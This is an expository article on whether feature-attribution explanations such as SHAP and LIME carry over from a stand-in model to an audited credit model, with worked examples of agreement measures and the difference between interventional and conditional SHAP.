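# Whether feature-importance explanations transfer between classifiers, and what this means for auditing one model by explaining another

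## Auditing a model by explaining a different one

Feature-importance explanations score how much each input to a predictive model contributes to its output. Auditors use them to find out what a model relies on when it assesses a loan application, a CV or a medical scan. But auditors often cannot inspect the model they have to judge, so one option is to explain a different model and apply the explanation to the one being audited.

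Suppose a financial regulator suspects that a lender's credit model penalises people for where they live, but the lender treats the model as a trade secret. The regulator has loan records similar to the lender's, which include incomes, debts, postcodes and who defaulted. Her staff train their own model on these records, and a standard explanation tool ranks postcode near the top for that model. Does this justify reporting that the lender's model relies on postcode?

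The case is invented, but regulators do face this problem. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model, either because it has too many parameters to communicate in full or because its maker wants to protect it. In the paper's empirical work, the lender builds its credit score from more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers. The paper's regulator at least receives a simplified description of the lender's own model, whereas the regulator with the postcode finding has a description of her own model instead.

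Even the firms that use such models may know little about them. Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). About 100 firms completed the 2026 round of the survey, and outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems those firms considered most important, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of the firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

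A credit model of this kind is a classifier that sorts applicants into those it predicts will repay and those it predicts will default. It takes in features, which are recorded facts about an applicant such as income or postcode, and computes a score, such as a 0.83 probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold and refuses everyone else, and that decision is the label. With a threshold of 0.80, applicants who score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label, so two models can approve exactly the same people and still assign them very different probabilities of repayment.

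The target model is the model being audited, and a stand-in is any other model whose explanation is used as evidence about the target. The regulator's stand-in is an independent model because her staff built it without using the outputs of the lender's model. If they had trained it to copy those outputs, it would be a surrogate.

### Four ways to score a feature

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to a model's output. In 2024, 81% of the UK financial firms using AI told the Bank of England that they used some explanation method; 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP, one of the methods below.

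Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when a feature's values are shuffled. For example, the analyst shuffles the postcodes among applicants, leaves the other columns unchanged and runs the model again. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, reported the result as the percentage rise in misclassified cases. One of his examples used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to tell Republicans from Democrats, and shuffling the votes on just one issue tripled the error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the idea to any model by dividing its loss (its average prediction error) after shuffling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The analyst needs the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs to measure the error.

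LIME explains one case at a time. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off, and run the model on each copy. They fit a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily and allowing only a few features into the sum. The weights are the explanation. They tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The weights for one post fell on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

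SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, and applied it to features. The calculation starts from the model's average output, the best guess before anyone knows anything about the applicant. It then reveals her features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The order of revealing usually matters, so the method averages over all orders. For feature *i*, with *F* the set of all features:

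$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. An applicant's attributions add up to her score minus the average score.

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds a constant, all this collapses if one treats the features as independent:

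$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \text{mean of } x_j)$$

Suppose the regulator's stand-in gives everyone 600 points, adds 2 for each thousand pounds of income, and takes off 10 for each percentage point of the default rate in the applicant's postcode area. The average applicant earns £40,000 and lives where 4% of borrowers default, so the average score is 640. An applicant who earns £30,000 and lives where 9% default scores 570. SHAP assigns 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 to income and −10 × (9 − 4) = −50 to postcode, and 640 − 20 − 50 is indeed 570. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant, here 600, as the starting value. The sum only works from the mean prediction.)

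Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input *x′* that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and add up, along the way, how steeply the output *F* responds to each feature:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

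The attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The slopes inside the integral are gradients, so the method suits neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly enough for gradients to be useful. It does not suit models that combine many decision trees, because their outputs change in steps and are flat in between. This matters for credit because gradient boosting, which despite its name usually builds this kind of tree model, was the most common model type in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, at 32% of reported uses.

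LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give a feature's importance for one case, whereas permutation importance is an average over many. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter overall and not locally, or the reverse. In the points example, the applicant lost more points for postcode than for income. But if incomes typically lie £15,000 from their mean and area default rates only 2 percentage points from theirs, the typical attribution is 30 points for income and 20 for postcode, so income ranks first on average. (The average has to ignore signs, because a linear model's signed attributions cancel to zero.) A refused applicant who wants to know why needs the attribution for her own case, while the regulator needs an average because its suspicion is about the lender's general practice.

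### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access to the target determines which of these methods she can run on it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish the trained model from the material around it (its training data, training procedure, and architecture without the learned weights). The surrounding material can suggest problems, but the same data or procedure can produce many different models, so only the trained model gives firm evidence of its own behaviour. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and reading its weights to inspecting every component, and they argue that an audit needs at least query access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than this. With queries alone, an auditor can attribute a decision to features only by altering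 inputs and watching the outputs, and they consider the results often misleading.

For attributions, four levels of access make the difference:

| Access to the target | What the auditor gets | Methods she can run on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most, material about how the developer built it | None |
| Labels | A decision for each input she submits | Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP, on yes/no outputs |
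| Scores | A number for each input she submits | The same, with finer resolution |
| Full | Weights, internal activations and gradients | All of these, plus integrated gradients where the model has usable gradients |

Commercial language models fall in different middle rows of this table. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) obtained log-probabilities, a form of score, from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them to users. Other cases fall between rows. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using scores already on public record. An auditor with only such records can read the target's past outputs but cannot request new ones.

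The regulator with the postcode finding is in the top row. She cannot run anything on the lender's model, so everything she says about it is based on her stand-in model.

### The inference in three premises

Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, made the step from one model to another explicit. They called it the "transferability of explainability": explain a classifier that you hold, and expect much the same features to matter to the closed one, even if the two learned from different data and use different subsets of features. Chlenski and colleagues raise the matter again for language models, where researchers study open models and hope that the findings carry over to closed ones. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

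1. The stand-in gives the same answers as the target on the relevant inputs.
2. Models that give the same answers rely on the same features.
3. The attribution method reports each model's reliance in comparable terms.

The conclusion is that features important in the stand-in are also important in the target. If all three premises hold, the regulator is justified in writing her sentence about postcode, but each premise could be false in a different way.

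An auditor can test premise 1 directly if she has some of the target's outputs. Without any, she is inferring from similar data that the models give the same answers, and Cen and Alur warn that models trained on the same data can differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The premise would be false if the two models scored people differently because the lender had trained on boom years and the regulator on a recession. It would also be false if the models agreed about most applicants but disagreed about applicants from the neighbourhoods that prompted the audit. Agreement on labels would not be enough for an audit of interest rates, which may depend on the score.

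The "relevant inputs" also include artificial ones created by the explanation method. Shuffling postcodes or switching features off creates applicants who never existed, and the attributions depend on each model's outputs for them. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley-style calculations, which mix the input with the baseline and may produce combinations very unlike anything in the training data. Two models that agree on every real applicant could still disagree on these artificial ones, and so have different attributions.

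Premise 2 would be false if two models could give the same answers while relying on different features. Suppose the loan file contains the same column under two names, and two otherwise identical models each read a different copy. They would return the same scores for everyone in the file, but shuffling the first copy would make only the first model less accurate. Real features are seldom exact duplicates, but they do overlap, as postcode and income presumably do. Fisher and colleagues observe that a variable important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another, so they study the whole set of models that predict nearly as well as the best, called the Rashomon set.

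Premise 2 is safe in the limiting case where two models return the same output for every possible input, not just the inputs on file. Integrated gradients then gives them identical attributions, however differently they were built. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a requirement for any attribution method. Most pairs of models that an auditor meets will lie somewhere between this case and the duplicated column, and the auditor cannot determine where by logic alone.

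Premise 3 concerns the explanation method, and it would be false if equal reliance produced unequal scores. Different methods can give different scores even for a single model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input limits the output. A Shapley calculation splits the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have moved. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

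Using the same method for both models does not remove the difficulty, because attributions also depend on the method's settings. SHAP has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using values that are likely given the known features, but to simplify computation they often draw the missing values as if the features were independent. When postcode and income are correlated, these two choices can give different attributions for the same model. Changing the reference population can also change the attributions, because the linear formula compares each applicant with a mean, which may differ between the lender's customers and the regulator's records. If the lender later handed over its own SHAP report, postcode might rank differently there than in the regulator's report, even if the two models were identical.

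## What it means for an explanation to transfer

Suppose the lender hands over its SHAP report, and its settings match the regulator's. The regulator then has two lists of feature scores, one for her stand-in and one for the target. The lists will almost certainly differ, so whether her explanation has transferred depends on which differences matter and how much difference is acceptable.

In their formal definition of the "transferability of explainability", Rosenberg and colleagues require only that an explanation algorithm's output "would be similar" for two models of different types with similar training data and features. This wording is closer to a prediction than a definition, and it sets no standard of similarity. The rest of their paper contains several standards, and two models can meet one and fail another. They treat the output as a list of weights, one per feature, which suggests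 comparing the sizes of the weights. Their commentary refers to a shared group of high-impact features, while their experiments compare whole rankings. For their practical purpose, changing the features that ranked highest in the stand-in had to change the target's verdict.

### Five senses of transfer

If the full ranking transfers, all features, including postcode and income, have the same order in both models. Few audits need this, because nobody will act on the exact rank of a minor feature.

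A more practical condition is agreement on the top features, meaning that the same few features lead both lists, in any order. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

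Even if the rankings match, the signs may differ. Postcode could rank third in both models while a high local default rate lowers the score in the stand-in and raises it in the target. A report that the lender penalises people from such areas would then be the opposite of the truth. Direction mattered to 19 of the 25 data scientists.

The importance values may also differ in size. Postcode could rank third in both models, with the same sign, but lower a typical applicant's score by 50 points in one and 2 points in the other. Nearly all of Krishna's interviewees (24) considered raw values incomparable, but they were talking about applying different methods to one model, and methods such as LIME and SHAP produce values on different scales. A regulator who runs SHAP on both models can compare sizes if the models' outputs are in the same units.

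An explanation is useful on the target if acting on it changes the target's output. To test this, the auditor alters the features that rank highest in the stand-in and observes how the target responds. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes this kind of test from directly comparing two models' explanations. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) tests usefulness by checking whether features selected by explaining one neural network also work for networks of other designs trained on the same kind of data. An explanation can be useful without being accurate. If income ranks first in the stand-in and second in the target, changing income will probably still change the target's score.

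An explanation transfers from a stand-in model to a target model to the degree that the two models' attributions agree. A claim of transfer means little unless it specifies the explanation method, the cases and the measure of agreement.

### Neighbouring ideas

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Other classifiers often get the same input wrong, and researchers call this transfer too. Like Rosenberg and colleagues, we distinguish this from the transfer of explanations, where the account of which features matter carries over from one classifier to another. One kind of transfer can occur without the other. If an attacker changes an applicant's income and postcode together, the decisions of a model that relies on income and a model that relies on postcode may both change.

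Disagreement between explanation methods is a separate question from transfer. Krishna and colleagues study it by applying different methods to the same model. Testing transfer requires applying the same method to different models, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) does. Rosenberg and colleagues don't clearly separate the two questions. They illustrate their definition with a picture of a garter snake in which three algorithms highlight much the same pixels, which is agreement between methods. They also argue that transfer holds even across explanation algorithms.

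The evidence for that last claim is poor. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) applied several methods to DistilBERT, a small language model, and compared their rankings of words on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, the score was about 0.11 between LIME and integrated gradients, and 0.55 between integrated gradients and a closely related version of SHAP.

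Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their rank correlation with other methods, because no method has been established as the standard. This objection applies less to measuring transfer, where the target's own attributions are the standard because the auditor wants to know what the method would have produced on the target. Agreement still does not show that the method describes either model correctly. Low agreement does not necessarily mean the explanations are faulty either, since different architectures may have learned different but equally valid reasons, as the DFKI catalogue points out.

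Prediction agreement is how closely two models' outputs match, and it should be reported separately from attribution agreement. Thackshanaramana counts two models as equivalent if they give the same label to every case in a dataset. Chlenski and colleagues compare scores instead, and compute one figure for predictions and another for attributions. Models can agree in their predictions and differ in their attributions, like the pair with the duplicated column. The reverse can also happen. If the regulator's points model started everyone at 550 instead of 600, every SHAP value would stay the same, because the constant cancels out, but the applicant who scored 570 would score 520. With a pass mark of 560, the original model would approve her and the changed one would refuse her.

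### Measuring agreement on five features

Suppose SHAP gives these average attributions, ignoring signs, for five features in a stand-in and a target:

| Feature | Stand-in | Rank | Target | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 5 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.17 | 3 |
| E | 0.07 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. With *n* features, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks,

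$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and asks whether both models put them in the same order. With *P* pairs in the same order and *Q* in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five features make ten pairs. The models rank three pairs in opposite orders (A and B, C and D, and C and E) and the other seven in the same order, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Rho and tau both run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, but they usually give different values for the same data, so a tau of 0.4 in one paper does not necessarily mean less agreement than a rho of 0.6 in another.

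Both measures count a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) corrects this by weighting each pair of features. In the version Vigna prefers, a feature in position *p* has weight 1/*p*, and a pair's weight is the sum of its two features' weights. Weighted tau is the weight of the pairs in agreement minus the weight of the pairs in disagreement, divided by the total weight of all pairs. Because the two models rank the features differently, Vigna calculates it once with each model's positions and averages the results. The example scores about 0.44. Weighted tau would be 0.67 if the models differed only in the order of A and B, and 0.90 if they differed only in the order of D and E. Plain tau would be 0.8 in both cases.

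Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked features that both models have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|\text{top}_k(\text{stand-in}) \cap \text{top}_k(\text{target})|}{k}$$

Here the top-1 overlap is 0, because the stand-in's leading feature is A and the target's is B. The top-2 overlap is 1, and the top-3 overlap is 2/3. An auditor who reports only one of these can make the match look perfect or non-existent by choosing *k*, so she should choose it before seeing the results. Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions, including rank agreement, which counts a feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. No feature in the example does, so rank agreement is 0 for every *k*.

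The remaining measure, r², uses the scores themselves. It is the square of r, the ordinary correlation between the two columns of attributions, and gives the share of the variation in one column that a linear function of the other explains. In the example it is about 0.31. r² depends on the sizes of the attributions but does not test whether they match. If every attribution in the target were ten times larger, r² would stay the same. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so two models with exactly opposite attributions have an r² of 1. For this reason, r should accompany r².

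Measures computed on absolute values ignore signs. Suppose B's attribution in the target is really −0.40. If the auditor ranks features by absolute value, as is usual, rho, tau and the overlaps don't change. But r² on the signed scores drops from 0.31 to almost zero, and the share of top-2 features that match in both identity and sign (Krishna and colleagues' sign agreement) falls from 1 to 1/2.

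Thackshanaramana uses rho because practitioners and regulators work with rankings, and treats a rho below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. The example's rho of 0.6 is above that threshold. Yet a refused applicant who asked for the main reason would be told A under one model and B under the other.

### How much agreement chance would produce

An auditor can't easily interpret a raw figure without knowing what unrelated models would score. The table gives the average result when the target's five scores are assigned to the features at random.

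| Measure | Example | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | 0.44 | 0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.40 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| r² | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The top-3 overlap of 2/3 is very weak evidence of agreement. Any two sets of three features out of five must share at least one, and 70% of random rankings would match or exceed the example's overlap. Even a rho of at least 0.6 would occur by chance about one time in six. A single comparison of five features is too little data to establish anything, so researchers average over many cases or pool them.

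An average of zero can also mislead. Weighted tau puts so much weight on the top few features that a single random ranking can score well away from zero, even in a long list. Rosenberg and colleagues' random rankings scored up to 0.12 on weighted tau, compared with about 0.01 on plain tau.

A random ranking is also a weak baseline. Any competent credit model will presumably give some importance to existing debts, so two models can beat a random ranking without having anything more specific in common. Chlenski and colleagues show how to set a stronger baseline. They gave language models yes/no questions about a passage, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and took the change in the model's preference for one answer over the other as that sentence's attribution. When they shuffled one model's attributions among all the sentences, the r² between models fell to zero. Shuffling only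 among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers, left an r² of 0.175. Most of this came from the question itself, because deleting it moves any model away from its answer. Without the question sentences, r² was 0.017. A credit auditor could build a similar baseline from what she would have guessed about the target model before training a stand-in.

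Statistical significance can't replace such a comparison, because it depends on the length of the list. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared two kinds of importance score for the words of film reviews. In a set of single sentences averaging 19 words, mean tau was 0.38 to 0.40, and a little under 60% of the correlations were significant. In a set of full reviews averaging 179 words, mean tau was 0.37, and almost all the correlations were significant.

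### How much agreement is possible

Agreement between two models' explanations also has an upper limit, because an explanation method may give different results for the same model. SHAP usually takes its fill-in values from a sample of records, and a different sample can change the feature ranking for the same applicant and model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this on several datasets by explaining each fixed model five times with samples of 100 records. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs.

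So this network's top-1 overlap with itself is only about 0.57. If an auditor used the same method and found a top-1 overlap of 0.50 between a stand-in and this network, that would be close to the best she could expect, though it looks low on its own. Chance would give 0.10 with ten features. The 0.57 ceiling is specific to this model and data. On two smaller datasets, one of them also about credit, the same type of network ranked its usual top feature first in 96–97% of runs.

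The ceiling also depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between runs with reference levels from artificially disturbed explanations. The distance between the two lists of raw attributions practically never exceeded its reference level, but for the neural network on Give Me Some Credit, disagreement in the top three features exceeded its reference level in 49% of comparisons. Tiny changes in size can reorder features with nearly equal attributions, so an auditor who reports a ranking can't rely on a stability check that measures only size.

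Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random records with a fixed number of cluster averages, which raised the ceiling artificially by making repeated runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features then differed from those of an explanation based on all the training records by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random records. Averaging repeated runs with random records is safer but slow, since one run over 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

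If each model's attributions are a stable signal plus independent noise, the r² between two models has a ceiling equal to the product of their self-correlations. A model's self-correlation is the correlation between its attributions on two runs. Chlenski and colleagues found self-correlations of 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so the highest r² one could expect between these two models is 0.953 × 0.958, or about 0.91. The open models they ran themselves produced exactly the same attributions when rerun, so the ceiling for any two of those is 1.

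### Ties and long tails

Models often have a few important features and a long tail of others that hardly matter. The order within the tail is mostly noise, but rho and tau give it as much weight as the order of the important features. Raw attributions from the two GPT-4o runs correlated at 0.953, but their rho was only 0.869. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the gap to the many sentences whose attributions were close to zero.

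A larger example shows how severe this can be. Suppose two models have 25 features, of which the same five matter, and the other 20 have tiny attributions in random order. If the models agree perfectly on the order of the five, tau averages 0.37. If that order is also random, tau averages 0.33. The order of those five features is almost everything an auditor cares about, yet it barely changes tau. Weighted tau separates the two cases better, averaging about 0.68 and 0.58, but the gap is still modest.

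Vigna found the same problem in rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages. Two standard scores, the number of incoming links and PageRank, put nearly the same pages at the top, yet tau between them was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. His weighted tau was 0.95, which fits the visible similarity of the lists. But this value depends on the weights, so studies should report the weighting scheme with a weighted tau, just as they should report *k* with an overlap. When Vigna made the weights fall off more slowly, the result was 0.76, and when he made them fall off faster, it was 1.00.

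Ties create the opposite distortion. A decision tree gives exactly zero importance to features it never uses, and LIME does so to every feature it leaves out of its sum. The usual formula for tau handles this by counting the ties in each ranking:

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

*T* is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and *U* the number tied only in the second; pairs tied in both are excluded. If the 20 minor features score exactly zero in both models instead of nearly zero, tau is 1 when the order of the five important features matches, and still averages 0.91 when that order is random, because most of the remaining pairs compare a used feature with an unused one. Software that breaks ties by column order inflates tau further in the random case, since it puts the unused features in the same order for both models and counts 190 meaningless pairs as agreement.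 If the auditor reports tau for the five used features alone, it is 1 when their order matches and averages 0 when their order is random.

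## Whether an attribution describes the model or the data

Even a perfect match between two models' attributions helps the regulator only if the attributions describe the models. Premise 3 assumes that they do. But versions of SHAP differ in how they remove a feature, and one version's attributions partly describe the applicants. Under that version, two models' attributions can match because their applicants are alike.

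### Two ways to remove a feature

SHAP can fill in unrevealed features in two ways. Interventional SHAP chooses values without regard to the applicant's other features. If her income is revealed but her postcode is not, it draws postcodes from the whole population. Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, draws only postcodes that are likely for someone with her income.

Suppose the lender's model never receives the postcode. It gives everyone 600 points and adds 2 for each thousand pounds of income, so the average applicant, who earns £40,000, scores 680. The applicant from the earlier example earns £30,000, lives where 9% of borrowers default, and scores 660. People in areas like hers earn £32,000 on average.

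| Revealed so far | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 680 | 680 |
| Income | 660 | 660 |
| Postcode | 680 | 664 |
| Both | 660 | 660 |

In the interventional column, revealing the postcode never changes the score, so postcode gets 0 and income gets −20. In the conditional column, revealing the postcode first lowers the expected score by 16, because it suggests a low income, while revealing it second changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two effects, so postcode gets −8 and income gets the remaining −12, even though the model never received the postcode.

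The general case is as simple. Let the model be $f = \beta x_1$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from their means, and correlated at $\rho$. Interventional SHAP gives $x_2$ zero, while conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = \beta x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta x_2$$

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the same point for linear models with any number of features. The interventional version always assigns zero to a feature whose coefficient is zero, but the conditional version is guaranteed to do so only if the feature is independent of the others.

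*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect in US health survey data. The researchers trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. Interventional SHAP gave BMI no importance, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the relative importance of the features the model used.

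They argue that neither version of SHAP is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about a model or about the world. Their example of wanting to learn about a model is a refused loan applicant. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional rankings. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model interventional SHAP ranks features by how much the output changes when each is set to its average.

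In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen et al. illustrate describing the data with a search for the genes that affect how a leukaemia responds to drugs. They took real gene measurements from patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped.

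The regulator's question about postcode is about the model rather than the data, since she wants to know what one lender's model does. But the interventional version relies on impossible applicants, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these can mislead when features are highly correlated. Yet analysts in the same study rated a variant that ignores correlations as the clearest. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to resolve the dispute by splitting each attribution into a part due to the model and a part due to correlations. Under the simplest such split, the −8 for postcode would be 0 from the model and −8 from the data.

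### Why attributions that follow the data transfer better

Conditional SHAP has an advantage for anyone who wants to explain one model with another. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that two models' conditional attributions can differ no more than their predictions do. For models *f* and *g*, averaging over real cases *X*:

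$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i^f - \phi_i^g\bigr)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X) - g(X)\bigr)^2}$$

If the stand-in's scores are typically within 5 points of the target's, in this root-mean-square sense, then its attributions for all features taken together are also within 5 points of the target's. Premise 1 is then enough, whether or not premise 2 is true.

Interventional SHAP does not guarantee similar attributions for models that make similar predictions. In one of the paper's examples, two features are nearly identical. One model adds them together, and another doubles the first and ignores the second, so their predictions are almost the same. As the features become more alike, the two models' conditional attributions converge, but their interventional attributions remain different because interventional SHAP splits the credit between the features in the first model and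 gives it all to one feature in the second.

The gap can open even for a model that does nothing. Suppose 10% of applicants earn over £150,000, another 10% live in areas where more than 15% of borrowers default, and nobody is in both groups. A model returns 100 for people in both groups and 0 for everyone else, so every real applicant gets 0. Interventional SHAP still gives a high earner +5 for income and −5 for postcode, because it combines her income with other people's postcodes. Conditional SHAP gives her 0 for both. (This adapts another of Miroshnikov and colleagues' examples.)

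But conditional attributions transfer well because they leave out much of what distinguishes one model from another. For the two models that each read a different copy of a duplicated column, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the copies, so the attributions are identical and the auditor can't tell which copy either model uses. Similarly, if the regulator's stand-in matches the lender's scores closely, her conditional finding about postcode will carry over whether or not the lender's model receives postcodes. She could report that the lender's scores tend to be lower for people from certain areas, but not that the model uses their postcodes.

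The weaker finding may still be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the developer has removed the feature, and that conditional SHAP can reveal this. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

The guarantee concerns scores, so it doesn't cover two models that agree only on labels. It also assumes exact conditional expectations, which auditors have to estimate. It limits how much the attributions can differ, but doesn't guarantee that features keep the same ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that if two correlated features have equal effects, retrained models can rank them in opposite orders even under conditional SHAP. The two results are compatible because a tiny change in attribution can reorder features that are nearly tied.

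The experiments in that paper are weaker evidence than the proof. When two features were correlated at 0.9 and had equal effects, their order flipped about half the time across 20 boosted tree models. The flips stopped once the effects were 1.1 and 0.9. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they used the interventional mode of a standard software package, which does not compute true conditional SHAP.

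### Agreement from an insensitive explainer

An explanation method that returned the same ranking for every model would produce perfect agreement but reveal nothing about any of them. Guided backpropagation comes close to this for images. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite an earlier finding that it picks out the edges in a picture regardless of the network's weights or training data. Attention scores that agree across language models may likewise reveal little about those models. For tabular data, the best evidence concerns LIME.

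*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compares LIME and SHAP across many models. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers often don't know the correct output but know how two outputs should relate. The correct attributions are also unknown, but changing the feature ranked first for a model should move its prediction more than changing the feature ranked last.

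They trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices with 8 features and 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements. (The models predict numbers, a price or a quality rating, so they are not classifiers.) They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing, all boosted, and 27 for wine, of which 16 were random forests or similar tree ensembles and 11 were boosted. They explained each model on 50 test cases with both methods, then shifted features to see how the predictions changed.

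| Result | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Of these, pairs in which the models' responses did not bear out the difference | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few to measure |
| Pairs with the same top feature whose predictions moved in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Cases where the top feature did not move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
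| Low-ranked features that still had a noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two attributions were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Under LIME, nearly all 27 wine models have the same top feature in every test case. Under SHAP, 12% of the pairs differ. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one chemical measurement dominates or LIME hides differences between the models, and both are plausible. Much of the agreement is probably real, since the top feature also matches in 88% of pairs under SHAP. Some of SHAP's extra variety may be noise, because repeated runs of SHAP on one model can disagree about the top feature. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of the differences come from the explainer, because the models' responses confirmed them about as rarely as chance would predict.

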